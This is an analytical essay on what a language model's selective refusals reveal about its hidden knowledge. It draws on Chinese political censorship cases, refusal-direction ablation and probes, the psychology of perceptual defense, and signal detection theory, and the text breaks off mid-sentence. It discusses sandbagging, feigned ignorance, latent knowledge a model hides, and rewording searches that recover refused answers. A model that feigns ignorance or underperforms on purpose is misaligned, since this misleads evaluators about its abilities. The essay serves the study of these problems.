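# Inferring hidden comprehension from selective refusal in language models

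## What a refusal might reveal

Selective refusal occurs when a language model declines, for whatever reason, to answer some questions but answers others that match them in form and difficulty. The model must be telling the matched questions apart somehow, but researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from this. A single word may trigger the refusal, or the model may have hidden comprehension, meaning understanding or knowledge that it does not show in its answers.

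In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, and repeated each question over many separate conversations. Two of the questions make a good test case. One asks for the basic facts of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre, and the other for those of the 1911 Revolution, which ended imperial rule. In Chinese, the two sentences are identical except for the four-character name of the event. BaiChuan, a Chinese model from 2023, refused 60% of all the questions in Chinese, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, the topic that includes the 1989 question, and hardly ever on historical events, the topic that includes the 1911 question. Pan and Xu give these rates by topic and not by question, so the pair is best taken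 as an illustration of the pattern, in which a model declines to describe 1989 but readily describes 1911.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) also show, in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, that the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 refused a sensitive question about China but answered a comparable one about France. Fortune (2025) found that a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would not say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad but answered the same question about Donald Trump.

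### Four claims from one pair of questions

An observer of the 1989 and 1911 questions could draw four conclusions, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest interpretation is cue detection, in which something in the input, perhaps a single word, triggers the refusal. The two requests differ only in the event's name, so if the refusal recurs over repeated runs, the name, or something the model derives from it, must be the cause. The pair supports no stronger conclusion, because a list of forbidden strings that included the characters for "six-four", the usual Chinese shorthand for 4 June 1989, would produce the same two responses without any understanding. A cue can also have little to do with the request itself. DeepSeek declined to help Pan and Xu plan a visit to Mutianyu, a stretch of the Great Wall, and they suspect that the cause was a set of rock inscriptions in the area that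 praise Mao Zedong.

A stronger claim is that the model recognises the topic, meaning that it represents what the request is about or why it is sensitive. To support this claim, a tester has to vary the wording and the subject independently. Suppose the model still declines when a user describes the crackdown without naming it, but explains how two partners might split profits six to four, which in Chinese can be written with the same two characters as the crackdown's name. String matching would not explain this pattern. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, came close to such a test by changing only the place names and the word for the government in requests for help with lawful political activity. Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about a foreign country. However, the models may have been responding to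 the place names themselves.

Even on non-political questions, a model that responds to a cue may not recognize what is wrong. *RefusalBench* (2025) asks models to answer from supplied information, some of it flawed, and scores separately whether they refuse when they should and whether they can identify the reason. On one set of questions, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. It named the kind of flaw correctly 54.1% of the time.

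A refusal might also reveal answer knowledge, meaning that the model could give the correct answer under some ordinary condition. Recognising a topic does not imply this. A person may know that 4 June is a forbidden subject without knowing what happened that day, and the same could be true of a model. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left certain material, such as reports of collective action, largely absent from the Chinese digital text used to train models. One Chinese model in their study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. That answer may conceal the truth, or the model may have guessed because it never learned who Liu was. To show that a model knows what happened in 1989, the tester needs to obtain the correct answer from it in another run, wording or language.

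Sometimes the answer appears just before the refusal. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's app responded to a question about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The app began to reply that the picture was "Tank Man", from June 5, 1989, but then an apology replaced the text.

Even this falls short of the strongest claim, deliberate withholding, in which the model has the answer and holds it back as a policy or strategy. The reply broke off just after the word "Tiananmen", which suggests that a separate filter read the output and cut it short. If so, the refusal came from the software around the model, which had itself begun to answer. A model may also fail to produce an answer it has without deliberately withholding it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes factual questions on which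 a model ranks the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never writes it in 1,000 attempts. It compares this to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people may understand a word they cannot retrieve.

For the 1989 question, then, a tester would have to show both that the model has the answer and that the refusal works by withholding it. Written reasoning might help if it showed the model recalling the event and then deciding not to describe it. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it replies, but Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that when it censors a question about Chinese politics, it typically leaves the reasoning section empty and gives a stock reply. The empty section is more consistent with a reflex than a decision, but it doesn't rule out a decision, because a model can compute much that it never writes down.

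### How refusals arise

Most refusals in everyday use come from safety training. A language model first learns to continue text from a large corpus. Its developers then fine-tune it, training it further on selected examples and judgements of its responses, until it follows harmless instructions and declines harmful ones.

Developers can also use the same methods to filter political content. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, as Pan and Xu describe them, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. A developer can comply by removing material from the training data, by fine-tuning, or by placing a filter around the finished model. Very little fine-tuning may be enough. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen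 model, which then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The effect partly spread to sensitive subjects that the added examples did not cover.

Safety refusals and political refusals are easy to confuse from outside. Naseh and colleagues call it global censorship when models from different developers all decline, and local censorship when only the model under test does. When they examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them, because a large share of the prompts asked for something harmful by any standard. A tester who ran only the Chinese model would have attributed all those refusals to politics.

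Political filtering can also take forms other than open refusal. Of the roughly 10,000 censored responses that the same researchers collected from R1, 97.3% were standardised positive statements about China and only 2.7% were open refusals. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) describes newer models that change the subject, leave out information or recite a government-aligned account. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" misses these evasions, so the paper uses a second model to judge whether a response declines the question.

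In honest abstention, by contrast, the model declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Developers train for this too, because a model that admits ignorance invents fewer facts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with requests built on a shared template, such as how to find someone's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional, because no answer exists, and also if the person is real and the number is private, because answering would do harm.

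A model feigns ignorance when it has the answer but claims not to. Pan and Xu identify refusals by phrases that include "I do not know" and "I do not have" as well as "sorry". When they asked one Chinese model about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, it replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Feigned ignorance and honest abstention can be worded identically, so only separate evidence that the model knows the answer can distinguish them.

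### The refusal direction

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look past the wording. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activation, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation for the harmless set from the average for the harmful set:

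$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ for instruction $t$. Each layer and position yields one candidate vector, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. They scaled it to unit length, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and erased it from every activation by computing $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$. Refusal rates on harmful requests fell sharply. Adding the vector increased refusals, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

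Later work suggests that refusal may be more complex than a single switch. Son and colleagues used 213 sets of matched prompts to compute one direction for honest abstention and another for safety refusals. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They differed more in the last layers, where abstention was associated with words of uncertainty and safety refusals with words about law and privacy. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the signal for political refusals was distributed across many dimensions.

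A reading along the refusal direction would show that the model is about to decline the 1989 question, and perhaps on what kind of grounds, but not whether it has the answer. Removing the direction is more informative, because the model then has to write something else. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) put the question in Traditional Chinese to a Qwen model without its refusal mechanism, and the first sentence of the reply used the name "June Fourth incident". When the original Qwen did not refuse, it gave the official account of a "political turmoil" in Beijing.

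A more general tool is the probe, a simple classifier or direction that reads information from a model's internal activations. A researcher might train one to separate questions a model can answer from those it cannot. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that high probe accuracy is not by itself evidence of knowledge, since a question's wording may be enough to classify it. It therefore compares each probe with a baseline that uses only the question's text.

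### Cannot or will not

Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether a model is safe to release, so it matters whether a model cannot answer or will not. Suppose a model fails or declines most questions in a test of knowledge about pathogens. If it lacks the knowledge, the low score is roughly accurate. But if it is withholding the knowledge, a user who rewords the question or fine-tunes the model may get the answers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, an automated search for rewordings recovered answers to 74.5% of the English requests that Chinese-developed models had at first refused. Conversely, an evaluator who mistakes ignorance for concealment will overstate the danger and keep looking for knowledge that the model does not have.

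In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) gave the usual definition of the worrying case, sandbagging, as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. A model that scores badly out of ignorance is not sandbagging, because its underperformance is not strategic. Whether a trained refusal counts as sandbagging is disputed.

A broader version of the problem concerns latent knowledge, which is information a model represents internally whether or not it reports it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, set out the problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief tampers with a camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. The system may represent the theft internally, and its owners want to train it to report the theft. But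 they can reward only answers that look right to them, so a system that reports what a person would conclude from the camera gets the same reward as one that reports what it represents internally. This example involves no refusal, but as with the 1989 question, the output alone is not enough to determine what information the model has.

To test a method for finding hidden knowledge, researchers need to know already what the test models know. One option is to build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour such as concealing a particular fact. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, should produce a contrasting model that cannot answer, but if the unlearning is incomplete, the model may only appear ignorant. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that models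 trained artificially to conceal things may be poor stand-ins for models that do so as a result of ordinary development. They instead use censored Qwen3 models, which occasionally answer correctly on subjects they usually misrepresent.

The refusal of the 1989 question can be interpreted in two ways. One is that a model that reliably declines the sensitive question but answers its harmless counterpart understands what the sensitive question is about, and probably has the answer it does not give. The other is that training has linked certain features of the input to refusal, so the model can refuse without understanding the topic or having an answer.

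## The perceptual defense controversy

Psychologists once had a similar disagreement about people. In the late 1940s, several found that observers needed to look at a taboo word for longer than a neutral one before naming it. Some explained this as perceptual defense, a claimed tendency to recognise threatening or taboo stimuli more slowly than neutral ones. They thought the observer registers the word's meaning but briefly keeps it out of awareness. Others thought observers saw taboo words just as quickly and were only slower to say them. The argument lasted about thirty years, and much of it concerned what researchers can infer when a person fails to report something.

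Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman introduced the idea of perceptual defense in 1947. *A Further Study of Perceptual Defense* (Carlisle, 1963) describes how they timed 19 people as they gave an association to each of 99 words. They then showed each person their six slowest and six fastest words in a tachistoscope, a device that exposes an image for a small fraction of a second. Words with slower associations tended to need longer exposures, but the required exposure fell again for the slowest words of all. Bruner and Postman called the rise "defense" and the fall "vigilance".

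A theory with names for two opposite results can fit almost any outcome unless something other than the recognition times predicts which result will occur. Carpenter, Weiner and Carpenter (1956) tried to find such a predictor. They used a sentence-completion test to identify people who avoided sexual themes and people who dwelt on them. They then gave everyone stacks of carbon copies, each of a single word, ordered from the most blurred to the clearest. The avoiders tended to need clearer copies to recognize sexual words than control words, while the other group tended to recognize sexual words from blurrier copies.

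### McGinnies's experiment

Most of the later argument was about Elliott McGinnies's *Emotionality and Perceptual Defense* (1949). Eight men and eight women looked into a tachistoscope while McGinnies recorded their galvanic skin response, an electrical change in the skin that accompanies sweating and gives a rough measure of emotion. He showed them 11 neutral words, such as "apple", and seven charged ones, such as "whore" and "filth", and lengthened the exposure of each word until the observer reported it correctly. The exposure at which the observer succeeded was the word's recognition threshold.

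The threshold was on average 0.045 seconds higher for the charged words (t, the difference divided by its standard error of about 0.011 seconds, was 3.96). In the exposures before observers recognized a word, charged words also produced larger skin responses (t = 5.10). McGinnies also found that wrong guesses for neutral words more often resembled the word or contained part of it, while those for charged words were more often dissimilar words or nonsense. The observers denied holding anything back.

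McGinnies concluded that people learn to avoid unpleasant words much as they learn to avoid other unpleasant things, and that the avoidance starts before they recognise the word. Critics disputed the two inferences this conclusion depends on. The first is that the skin response shows observers had picked up the emotional meaning of a word they could not yet see. The second is that the threshold measures when observers saw the word rather than when they were willing to say it.

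### Rare words and embarrassing words

People recognise common words after shorter exposures than rare ones, so the charged words may have had high thresholds only because they were less familiar. When Bruner suggested this, McGinnies answered that the words were common enough in speech and that unfamiliarity did not explain why observers guessed nonsense. He also considered whether the skin responses reflected the effort of reading a difficult word. If so, words with higher thresholds should have produced larger responses, but the correlations were close to zero (−0.002 for neutral words and 0.077 for charged ones).

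In 1950, Davis Howes and Richard Solomon objected that McGinnies had not matched the two sets of words for frequency in the Thorndike–Lorge tables, which list how often 30,000 words appear in print. In an experiment a year later, they flashed words related to different personal values, such as religion, to 19 people whose values they had measured. Frequent words had lower thresholds than rare ones, and what a person valued made no systematic difference. Postman and Schneider then repeated the experiment with rare words that were less obscure ("blessing" where Howes and Solomon had used "chancels"), and for those words personal values did affect the threshold.

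Frequency in print is also a poor guide to how familiar people are with obscenities, which they hear far more often than they read. Zigler and Yospe (1960) therefore asked observers how familiar each word was, and found that the unpleasant words were more familiar than their frequency in print suggested. The taboo words still had higher thresholds. In a pilot study with 30 students, *'Taboo word' norms* (Sandwith and Evans, 1977) found no correlation between a word's frequency and perceptual defense, although a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate one. Fulkerson (1957) found that strongly taboo words had high thresholds if they were common and low ones if they were rare, which is hard for either side to explain. Familiarity probably accounts for some, but not all, of McGinnies's 0.045 seconds.

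Howes and Solomon's other objection has proved harder to answer. An observer who half sees "whore" on a laboratory screen has good reason to wait for another flash, because wrongly guessing an obscenity in front of a psychologist is more embarrassing than wrongly guessing "apple". In 1949 few people would even have expected a psychologist to show them such words. The recorded threshold therefore depends on both how much of the word observers could see and how sure they wanted to be before speaking. Observers' denials that they withheld words do little to separate the two, because someone too embarrassed to say a word may also be too embarrassed to admit having withheld it.

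Bitterman and Kniffin (1953) found signs of such waiting. They showed four taboo words to 80 people, and the average threshold dropped from 12 units on the first word to 7 on the fourth, while the threshold for neutral words stayed about the same. They inferred that people had at first kept quiet to get another look. Chodorkoff objected that if the participants had caught on to the experiment, their thresholds for neutral words should have fallen too. That does not follow, because nobody had a motive to hold back the neutral words.

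Freeman (1955) warned some observers that taboo words would appear. The warned men recognised the taboo words sooner than the neutral ones, but the warned women took longer to recognise them, as did everyone who wasn't warned. These results don't show whether people were slow to see the taboo words or reluctant to say them, because a warning can make people readier to say a word and also help them see it.

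McGinnies and Sherman (1952) replied more ingeniously by showing 22 students pairs of words and measuring the threshold for the second word, which was always neutral. The threshold was higher when the first word was taboo, even though nobody has a reason to suppress a neutral word. But an observer made cautious by a taboo word may still be cautious when the next word appears. McCarthy's dissertation on raised thresholds for emotional words lists another possibility from the literature, that a threatening word makes the observer flinch, which interferes with the response. The flinch could plausibly interfere with the response to the next word too.

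### Guesses from fragments

Observers can usually make out a few letters before they can read a whole word. Someone who sees only "-hore" may well guess "shore". In 1953, Postman built on this, proposing that observers interpret fragments through hypotheses, that some hypotheses come to mind more readily than others, and that a strong wrong hypothesis delays the right one. Observers would then be slow to recognize a taboo word even if they had no mechanism for avoiding it.

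Fragments can also explain the rest of McGinnies's results. A few letters may be enough to make an observer suspect an obscenity, and the suspicion alone may produce a skin response. An observer who suspects "bitch" but will not say it has to offer another word, which may look nothing like the one on the screen. McGinnies took the unlike and nonsense guesses as evidence against the familiarity objection, but on this reading they support the reluctance objection.

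The theory of competing hypotheses failed at least one test. In 1954, Freeman changed the first letters of two taboo words to get "hiss" and "muck". If rival guesses slow recognition, observers who expect taboo words should be slow to recognise these two. They made more taboo guesses before recognising the words, but their thresholds for "hiss" and "muck" were no higher than for other neutral words.

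Israel Goldiamond and William Hawkins showed in 1958 that guessing can produce apparent recognition thresholds even when people see no fragments of a stimulus. They had people practise nonsense syllables, some many times and others only a few, and then told them that the syllables would appear on a screen too faintly to read. The screen showed no syllables. When they scored the guesses against a list they had drawn up beforehand, the often-practised syllables had lower "thresholds", following the same logarithmic relation to frequency that others had found for real words. A recognition threshold can therefore look regular even when it reflects only which responses a person tends to give.

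### Skin responses to syllables that nobody could name

Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary (1951) avoided the problems of familiarity and embarrassment by using nonsense syllables. They paired five of ten syllables with electric shocks until those five produced a skin response by themselves. Then they flashed all ten at speeds that made them hard to read. Even when the observer named the wrong syllable, the skin response was larger on average if the flashed syllable was one of the shocked five. Lazarus and McCleary called this subception. Adams (1957) reviewed skin responses to shocked syllables that people had failed to identify in *Laboratory Studies of Behavior without Awareness*.

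The psychologist Charles Eriksen offered a plainer explanation, which he later summarised in an encyclopedia article, *Unconscious Perception*. Spoken answers and skin responses are both imperfect indicators of the same stimulus, and they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose, to simplify, that each response only sorts syllables into shocked and unshocked. Speech is right on 80% of 1,000 trials, the skin response is right on 65%, and their errors are independent. Speech then fails on 200 trials, and the skin response is right on 130 of these, compared with 100 expected by chance. The skin response fails on 350 trials, and speech is right on 280 of those. An investigator who examines only the trials on which speech failed will therefore find apparent unconscious knowledge, even though speech is the better indicator overall, as Eriksen notes it typically was in the subception experiments.

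The scoring also put speech at a disadvantage. An observer had to pick one syllable out of ten, and a wrong choice counted as a complete failure even if it shared most of its letters with the right syllable. The skin response only had to differ between two groups of syllables.

Goldiamond's *Indicators of Perception* (1958) extended this criticism to subliminal perception in general. He used "indicator" to mean any response that an experimenter takes as evidence that someone perceived something, such as saying "yes, I saw it", naming the stimulus, or choosing between options. Each indicator has its own biases, so differences in procedure can make two indicators give different results for the same stimulus, even if there is no division between conscious and unconscious perception.

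Eriksen's article explains how this happens with an ordinary sensory threshold. A tone is conventionally at threshold if people report it on, for example, half of the trials. Below that level they may still say "yes" more often than on trials with no tone, so they can hear something. They say "yes" more often if told not to miss any tone, and less often if told to avoid false reports. This kind of threshold therefore mixes sensitivity and criterion, for which signal detection theory later provided separate measures (d′ and c). A forced-choice test, such as asking which of four intervals contained the tone (25% correct by chance), avoids much of this difficulty and gives lower and more stable thresholds.

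### Eriksen's critique

In early work published in 1951, Eriksen found that psychiatric patients were slower to recognise pictures related to needs that disturbed them, and he took this as support for perceptual defense. By 1960 he had changed his mind. *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness* (Blake, 2020) quotes his review from that year, which concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that people can respond selectively to stimuli too weak for them to tell apart in words.

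In one of the disputed experiments, from 1958, Dixon flashed 12 words, some neutral and some sexual, so faintly and briefly that nobody could read them, and after each flash asked people to say the first word that came to mind. None of the guesses was correct. A week later Dixon gave the same people the list of 12 words, read out their old guesses one at a time, and asked which word on the list went best with each. They picked the word that had prompted the guess more often than expected by chance. The sexual words had also produced stronger skin responses. Dixon concluded that people had perceived the words unconsciously.

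Fuhrer and Eriksen repeated Dixon's experiment in 1960 and got the same matches. They then added control conditions, including one with brief exposures of inverted words, which keep their length and some of their shape but are much harder to read. The controls indicated that people had relied on the structure of the words, such as the number of letters, and not on their meaning, as Dixon had supposed. For example, someone who sees a long smudge may guess a long word, and a week later may match that guess to a long word on the list.

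Other researchers took up the criticism. According to *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), the field stopped trusting people's own statements that they had seen nothing. Experimenters compared a direct measure, in which they asked people for the information itself, with an indirect one, in which they looked for its effect on some other response. Reingold and Merikle helped to establish this design. Standards still varied. In 1983 Marcel treated people as unaware of a word if they scored below 60% on a test where chance was 50%, and Cheesman and Merikle could not reproduce the findings with stricter criteria. Some researchers today would assume that perception is conscious and put the burden of proof on anyone who claims it is unconscious.

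### The paradox of defense

Another objection was purely logical. A person must detect that a word is threatening before keeping it out of awareness, and so must apparently perceive the word in order to avoid perceiving it. Eriksen called this a "Judas eye" theory, after the peephole through which a doorkeeper inspects callers before letting them in.

Some defenders of subliminal perception proposed a cruder mechanism, which registers only whether something is dangerous or safe, pleasant or unpleasant. Eriksen answered that this could not work for words, because a word's emotional tone depends on small differences in its letters and their order. Any mechanism that could tell "whore" from "shore" would have to detect very fine differences. Bruner and Postman had offered a different solution in 1947, proposing that each kind of response has its own threshold and that an avoidance response can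 have a lower one than a verbal report.

Matthew Erdelyi developed this line of thought much further in *A New Look at the New Look* (1974). The New Look, a movement in which Bruner was a leading figure, studied how needs and values affect perception. Erdelyi argued that the paradox arises only if perception is a single, all-or-nothing event. By the 1970s cognitive psychologists described it as a sequence of stages. People look at only some things. A visual memory that fades within about a second holds more than anyone can report. Some of its contents pass into short-term memory, and people rehearse only some of those, then decide what to say.

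Selection can act at any of these stages, and processing at one stage can influence what gets through at another. A word can therefore activate a person's knowledge of its meaning without reaching the stage at which the person could name it. Perceptual defense would then be a special case of the ordinary selectivity that lets people follow one conversation in a crowded room and miss the others.

This resolves the paradox, because a system with several stages can respond to a word's meaning at one stage and fail to report the word at another. It doesn't show that this happened in McGinnies's observers. Reluctance to say a word is also a form of selection, at the last stage, and a delayed report doesn't indicate which stage caused the delay.

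### Experiments with less room for bias

Bootzin and Natsoulas (1965), in *Evidence for perceptual defense uncontaminated by response bias*, flashed either an anxiety-arousing or a neutral word, then had observers choose between two words of that type. A dislike of anxiety-arousing words could not affect accuracy, since it applied to both options. At an exposure of 0.03 seconds, observers were still less accurate with the anxiety-arousing words.

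This is much better evidence than McGinnies had, but it depends on the two kinds of pair being equally easy to tell apart by eye. The effect also shrank with repeated exposure until it was no longer significant, as one might expect if the words had at first surprised or distracted people. Testing extreme scorers on personality scales might have shown who defends and who does not, but their results were unexpected.

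In 1980 the journal *Perceptual and Motor Skills* published an experiment in which 32 college students decided whether a briefly shown string of letters was a real word. The students were slower and less accurate with taboo words than with neutral ones, and the article presented this as evidence free of response bias. The task removes the embarrassment of saying a taboo word, because the correct response to both taboo and neutral words is "word". But responses could still be biased, because a student who half reads an obscenity may doubt that the experimenter would show it, and may want more evidence before accepting it as a word. False alarms on the nonwords would not reveal this bias unless some nonwords resembled taboo words and others resembled neutral ones. The slower responses are also ambiguous, since a taboo word may hold a student's attention after the student has read it.

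A later study, *Perceptual and electroencephalographic registration of masked emotional words in defensiveness*, gave both sorts of task to the same 52 people. They first had to say the words aloud, including sexual ones, and later chose quietly among words from the same category. If people have difficulty only when saying the words aloud, the cause is probably their wish to make a good impression.

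Even a carefully controlled result needs to be reproducible. Gerald Blum used cartoons about a dog called Blacky, each representing a psychosexual conflict. In a 1955 experiment, people who tended to repress a conflict named the matching cartoon too rarely when it was on the screen, but not when it was absent, so a general reluctance to name it could not explain the result. Blum had reported related evidence for both defense and vigilance a year earlier. *Perceptual Vigilance and Defense Revisited* tested that claim on 16 people, using the same four pictures, speed and illumination, and found no support for it.

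Every experimental design leaves some alternative explanation open, so *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense* (Natsoulas, 1965) examined attempts to combine several designs. Operations converge when each rules out a different explanation and all support the same conclusion. The research on perceptual defense never quite achieved this. The bias-controlled experiments suggest that emotional words are somewhat harder to recognise under some conditions, but this falls well short of evidence for the unconscious censor that critics had found paradoxical.

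### From flashed words to refused questions

McGinnies's three measures have rough counterparts in a language model. The recognition threshold corresponds to how far a tester must change the conditions before the model answers correctly. The observer's failure to report the word corresponds to a refusal, and the skin response corresponds to internal activations read with a probe. A model that refuses the 1989 question, but whose activations clearly differ from those for the 1911 question, resembles an observer who sweats but does not name the word.

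Most of the controls also carry over. Given Howes and Solomon's point about frequency, the sensitive and the harmless subject should be about equally common in the training data. Otherwise, the model may have learned less about one of them. Harmless questions in the same form can serve as blank trials, showing how readily the model refuses anything at all. Following Bootzin and Natsoulas, a tester can require the model to choose among several equally sensitive answers. Chance performance is then known, and a score below it, which psychologists have also looked for in people, would be informative in itself. Fuhrer and Eriksen's inverted words could be adapted as prompts that keep the suspect characters but change the meaning, such as the request about splitting profits six to four. If a probe finds the answer to questions that the model refuses, Eriksen's arithmetic shows why the probe and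 the model's responses should be compared on all the questions, including those that the model answers.

The analogy fails in several places. A language model receives every character of the question, so it has no equivalent of a 0.03-second exposure. Its case is closer to what Eriksen called incidental perception, in which a person responds to a cue that is strong enough to notice but cannot report it afterwards. He thought this was more plausible than subliminal perception and somewhat better supported.

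The observer had to report what was on the screen, whereas a question about 1989 does not contain its own answer. Even if the theory of perceptual defense were completely right, it would therefore support only the claim that a model recognizes the topic, not that it knows the answer.

Activation along a model's refusal direction helps to produce the refusal, so it cannot serve as independent evidence that the model understands what it refuses. The skin response in perceptual defense experiments is different because sweating does not stop anyone from speaking. The same is true of the bodily signs used in the Concealed Information Test to detect whether a suspect recognises details of a crime.

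A language model is easier to test repeatedly than a human observer. Bitterman and Kniffin's observers changed as the experiment went on, and each one's response to a first taboo word could be measured only once. A tester can ask the same model the 1989 question a thousand times in separate conversations, with nothing carried over from one to the next.

The psychologists also treated response bias as a contaminant, whereas refusal training aims to produce it. Dulany's 1957 experiment comes closest to refusal training. He showed 32 people four simple shapes at once, too briefly to recognise, and asked them to press a button for the one that looked clearest. Half received a shock for choosing one particular shape, and the other half for choosing any of the other three. Afterwards, with the shocks off, 14 of the 16 in the first group had shifted away from that shape, and 13 of the 16 in the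 second group towards it. Dulany concluded that people can learn perceptual defense and vigilance. But the shocks followed the button presses, so they may have changed which button people pressed without changing how clear the shapes looked. Fine-tuning for refusal also acts on responses, so it leaves a similar doubt about what the model represents.

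## Separating sensitivity from response bias

A model that starts refusing the 1989 question more often may have become better at telling it apart from harmless questions, or it may have become more likely to refuse any question. The refusal rate for sensitive questions alone cannot distinguish these explanations, just as McGinnies's thresholds could not separate what observers saw from what they were willing to say. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, estimates the two separately, as sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). These estimates also require the rate at which the model refuses matched harmless questions.

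### The equal-variance model

The theory treats a yes-or-no decision as comparing an amount of evidence with a threshold. In an example from Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, someone looking down a foggy street combines the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and other hints into a single number, and concludes that somebody is there if the number is high enough. The number varies between occasions even when the scene is the same. For a language model, the evidence is whatever inclines it towards refusing, and it varies between questions and sometimes between runs.

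In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal distribution for both kinds of question, with the same standard deviation. Only relative distances matter, so one can set the standard deviation to 1 and put zero halfway between the two means. Sensitive questions then have a mean of $d'/2$ and harmless ones a mean of $-d'/2$, which makes $d'$ the distance between them in standard deviations. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds $c$. A refusal of a sensitive question counts as a hit, and a refusal of a matched harmless question as a false alarm. Their rates, $H$ and $F$, are

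$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The inverse of $\Phi$, written $z$, turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) = 0.84$. Applying it to both equations gives $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(F) = -d'/2 - c$. Subtracting the second from the first eliminates $c$, and adding them eliminates $d'$:

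$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A criterion of zero lies midway between the two means, and a negative criterion produces more refusals of every kind. Landy instead measures the criterion from the mean of the no-signal distribution, so values of c from different authors are not always comparable. Calling a refusal a "hit" does not imply that the model was right to refuse.

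A model that refuses 80% of sensitive questions and 20% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 1.68 and a $c$ of 0, since $z(0.8) = 0.84$ and $z(0.2) = -0.84$. Suppose its developer then rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and the rates rise to 95.4% and 50%. $z(H)$ is then 1.68 and $z(F)$ is 0, so $d'$ is still 1.68, but $c$ has dropped to −0.84. The model refuses 15 percentage points more of the sensitive questions but is no better at telling them from harmless ones. If it had still refused only 20% of the harmless questions, $d'$ would have risen to 2.53.

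Subtracting one rate from the other would wrongly suggest a loss of discrimination, because the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 45. Percentages bunch together near 0 and 100, and the $z$ transformation corrects for this if the evidence is normally distributed.

### Extreme rates and unequal variance

Models often refuse every question in a set or none of them, and $d'$ then has no finite value because $z(1)$ and $z(0)$ are infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a refusal and half a non-refusal to each set, so $h$ refusals in $n$ questions give a rate of $(h + 0.5)/(n + 1)$. In Landy's example, with 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in another 60, the correction lowers $d'$ only from 1.17 to 1.15.

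The correction matters much more when a model separates the two sets perfectly. A model that refuses all 8 sensitive questions and none of the 20 harmless ones gets a $d'$ of about 3.6. With 600 sensitive and 250 harmless questions, perfect separation gives about 6.0. A very high $d'$ therefore partly reflects the number of questions asked.

The assumption of equal variance can cause more trouble. Some sensitive questions name a forbidden event outright and others only allude to it, so the evidence may well vary more among sensitive questions than among harmless ones. For example, its standard deviation might be twice as large for sensitive questions, and the two means might differ by two standard deviations of the harmless distribution. With the threshold one such standard deviation above the harmless mean, the model refuses 69% of the sensitive questions and 16% of the harmless ones, and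 $d'$ is 1.5. Lowering the threshold to the harmless mean raises the rates to 84% and 50% but reduces $d'$ to 1.0, so a tester would report a loss of sensitivity even though only the threshold had moved.

Finding this out requires hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds. A plot of one against the other is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. When the evidence is normal, plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ turns the curve into a straight line, whose slope $s$ is the standard deviation for harmless questions divided by that for sensitive ones. Equal variance gives a slope of 1, and the example above gives 0.5. With the slope known, a tester can replace $d'$ with

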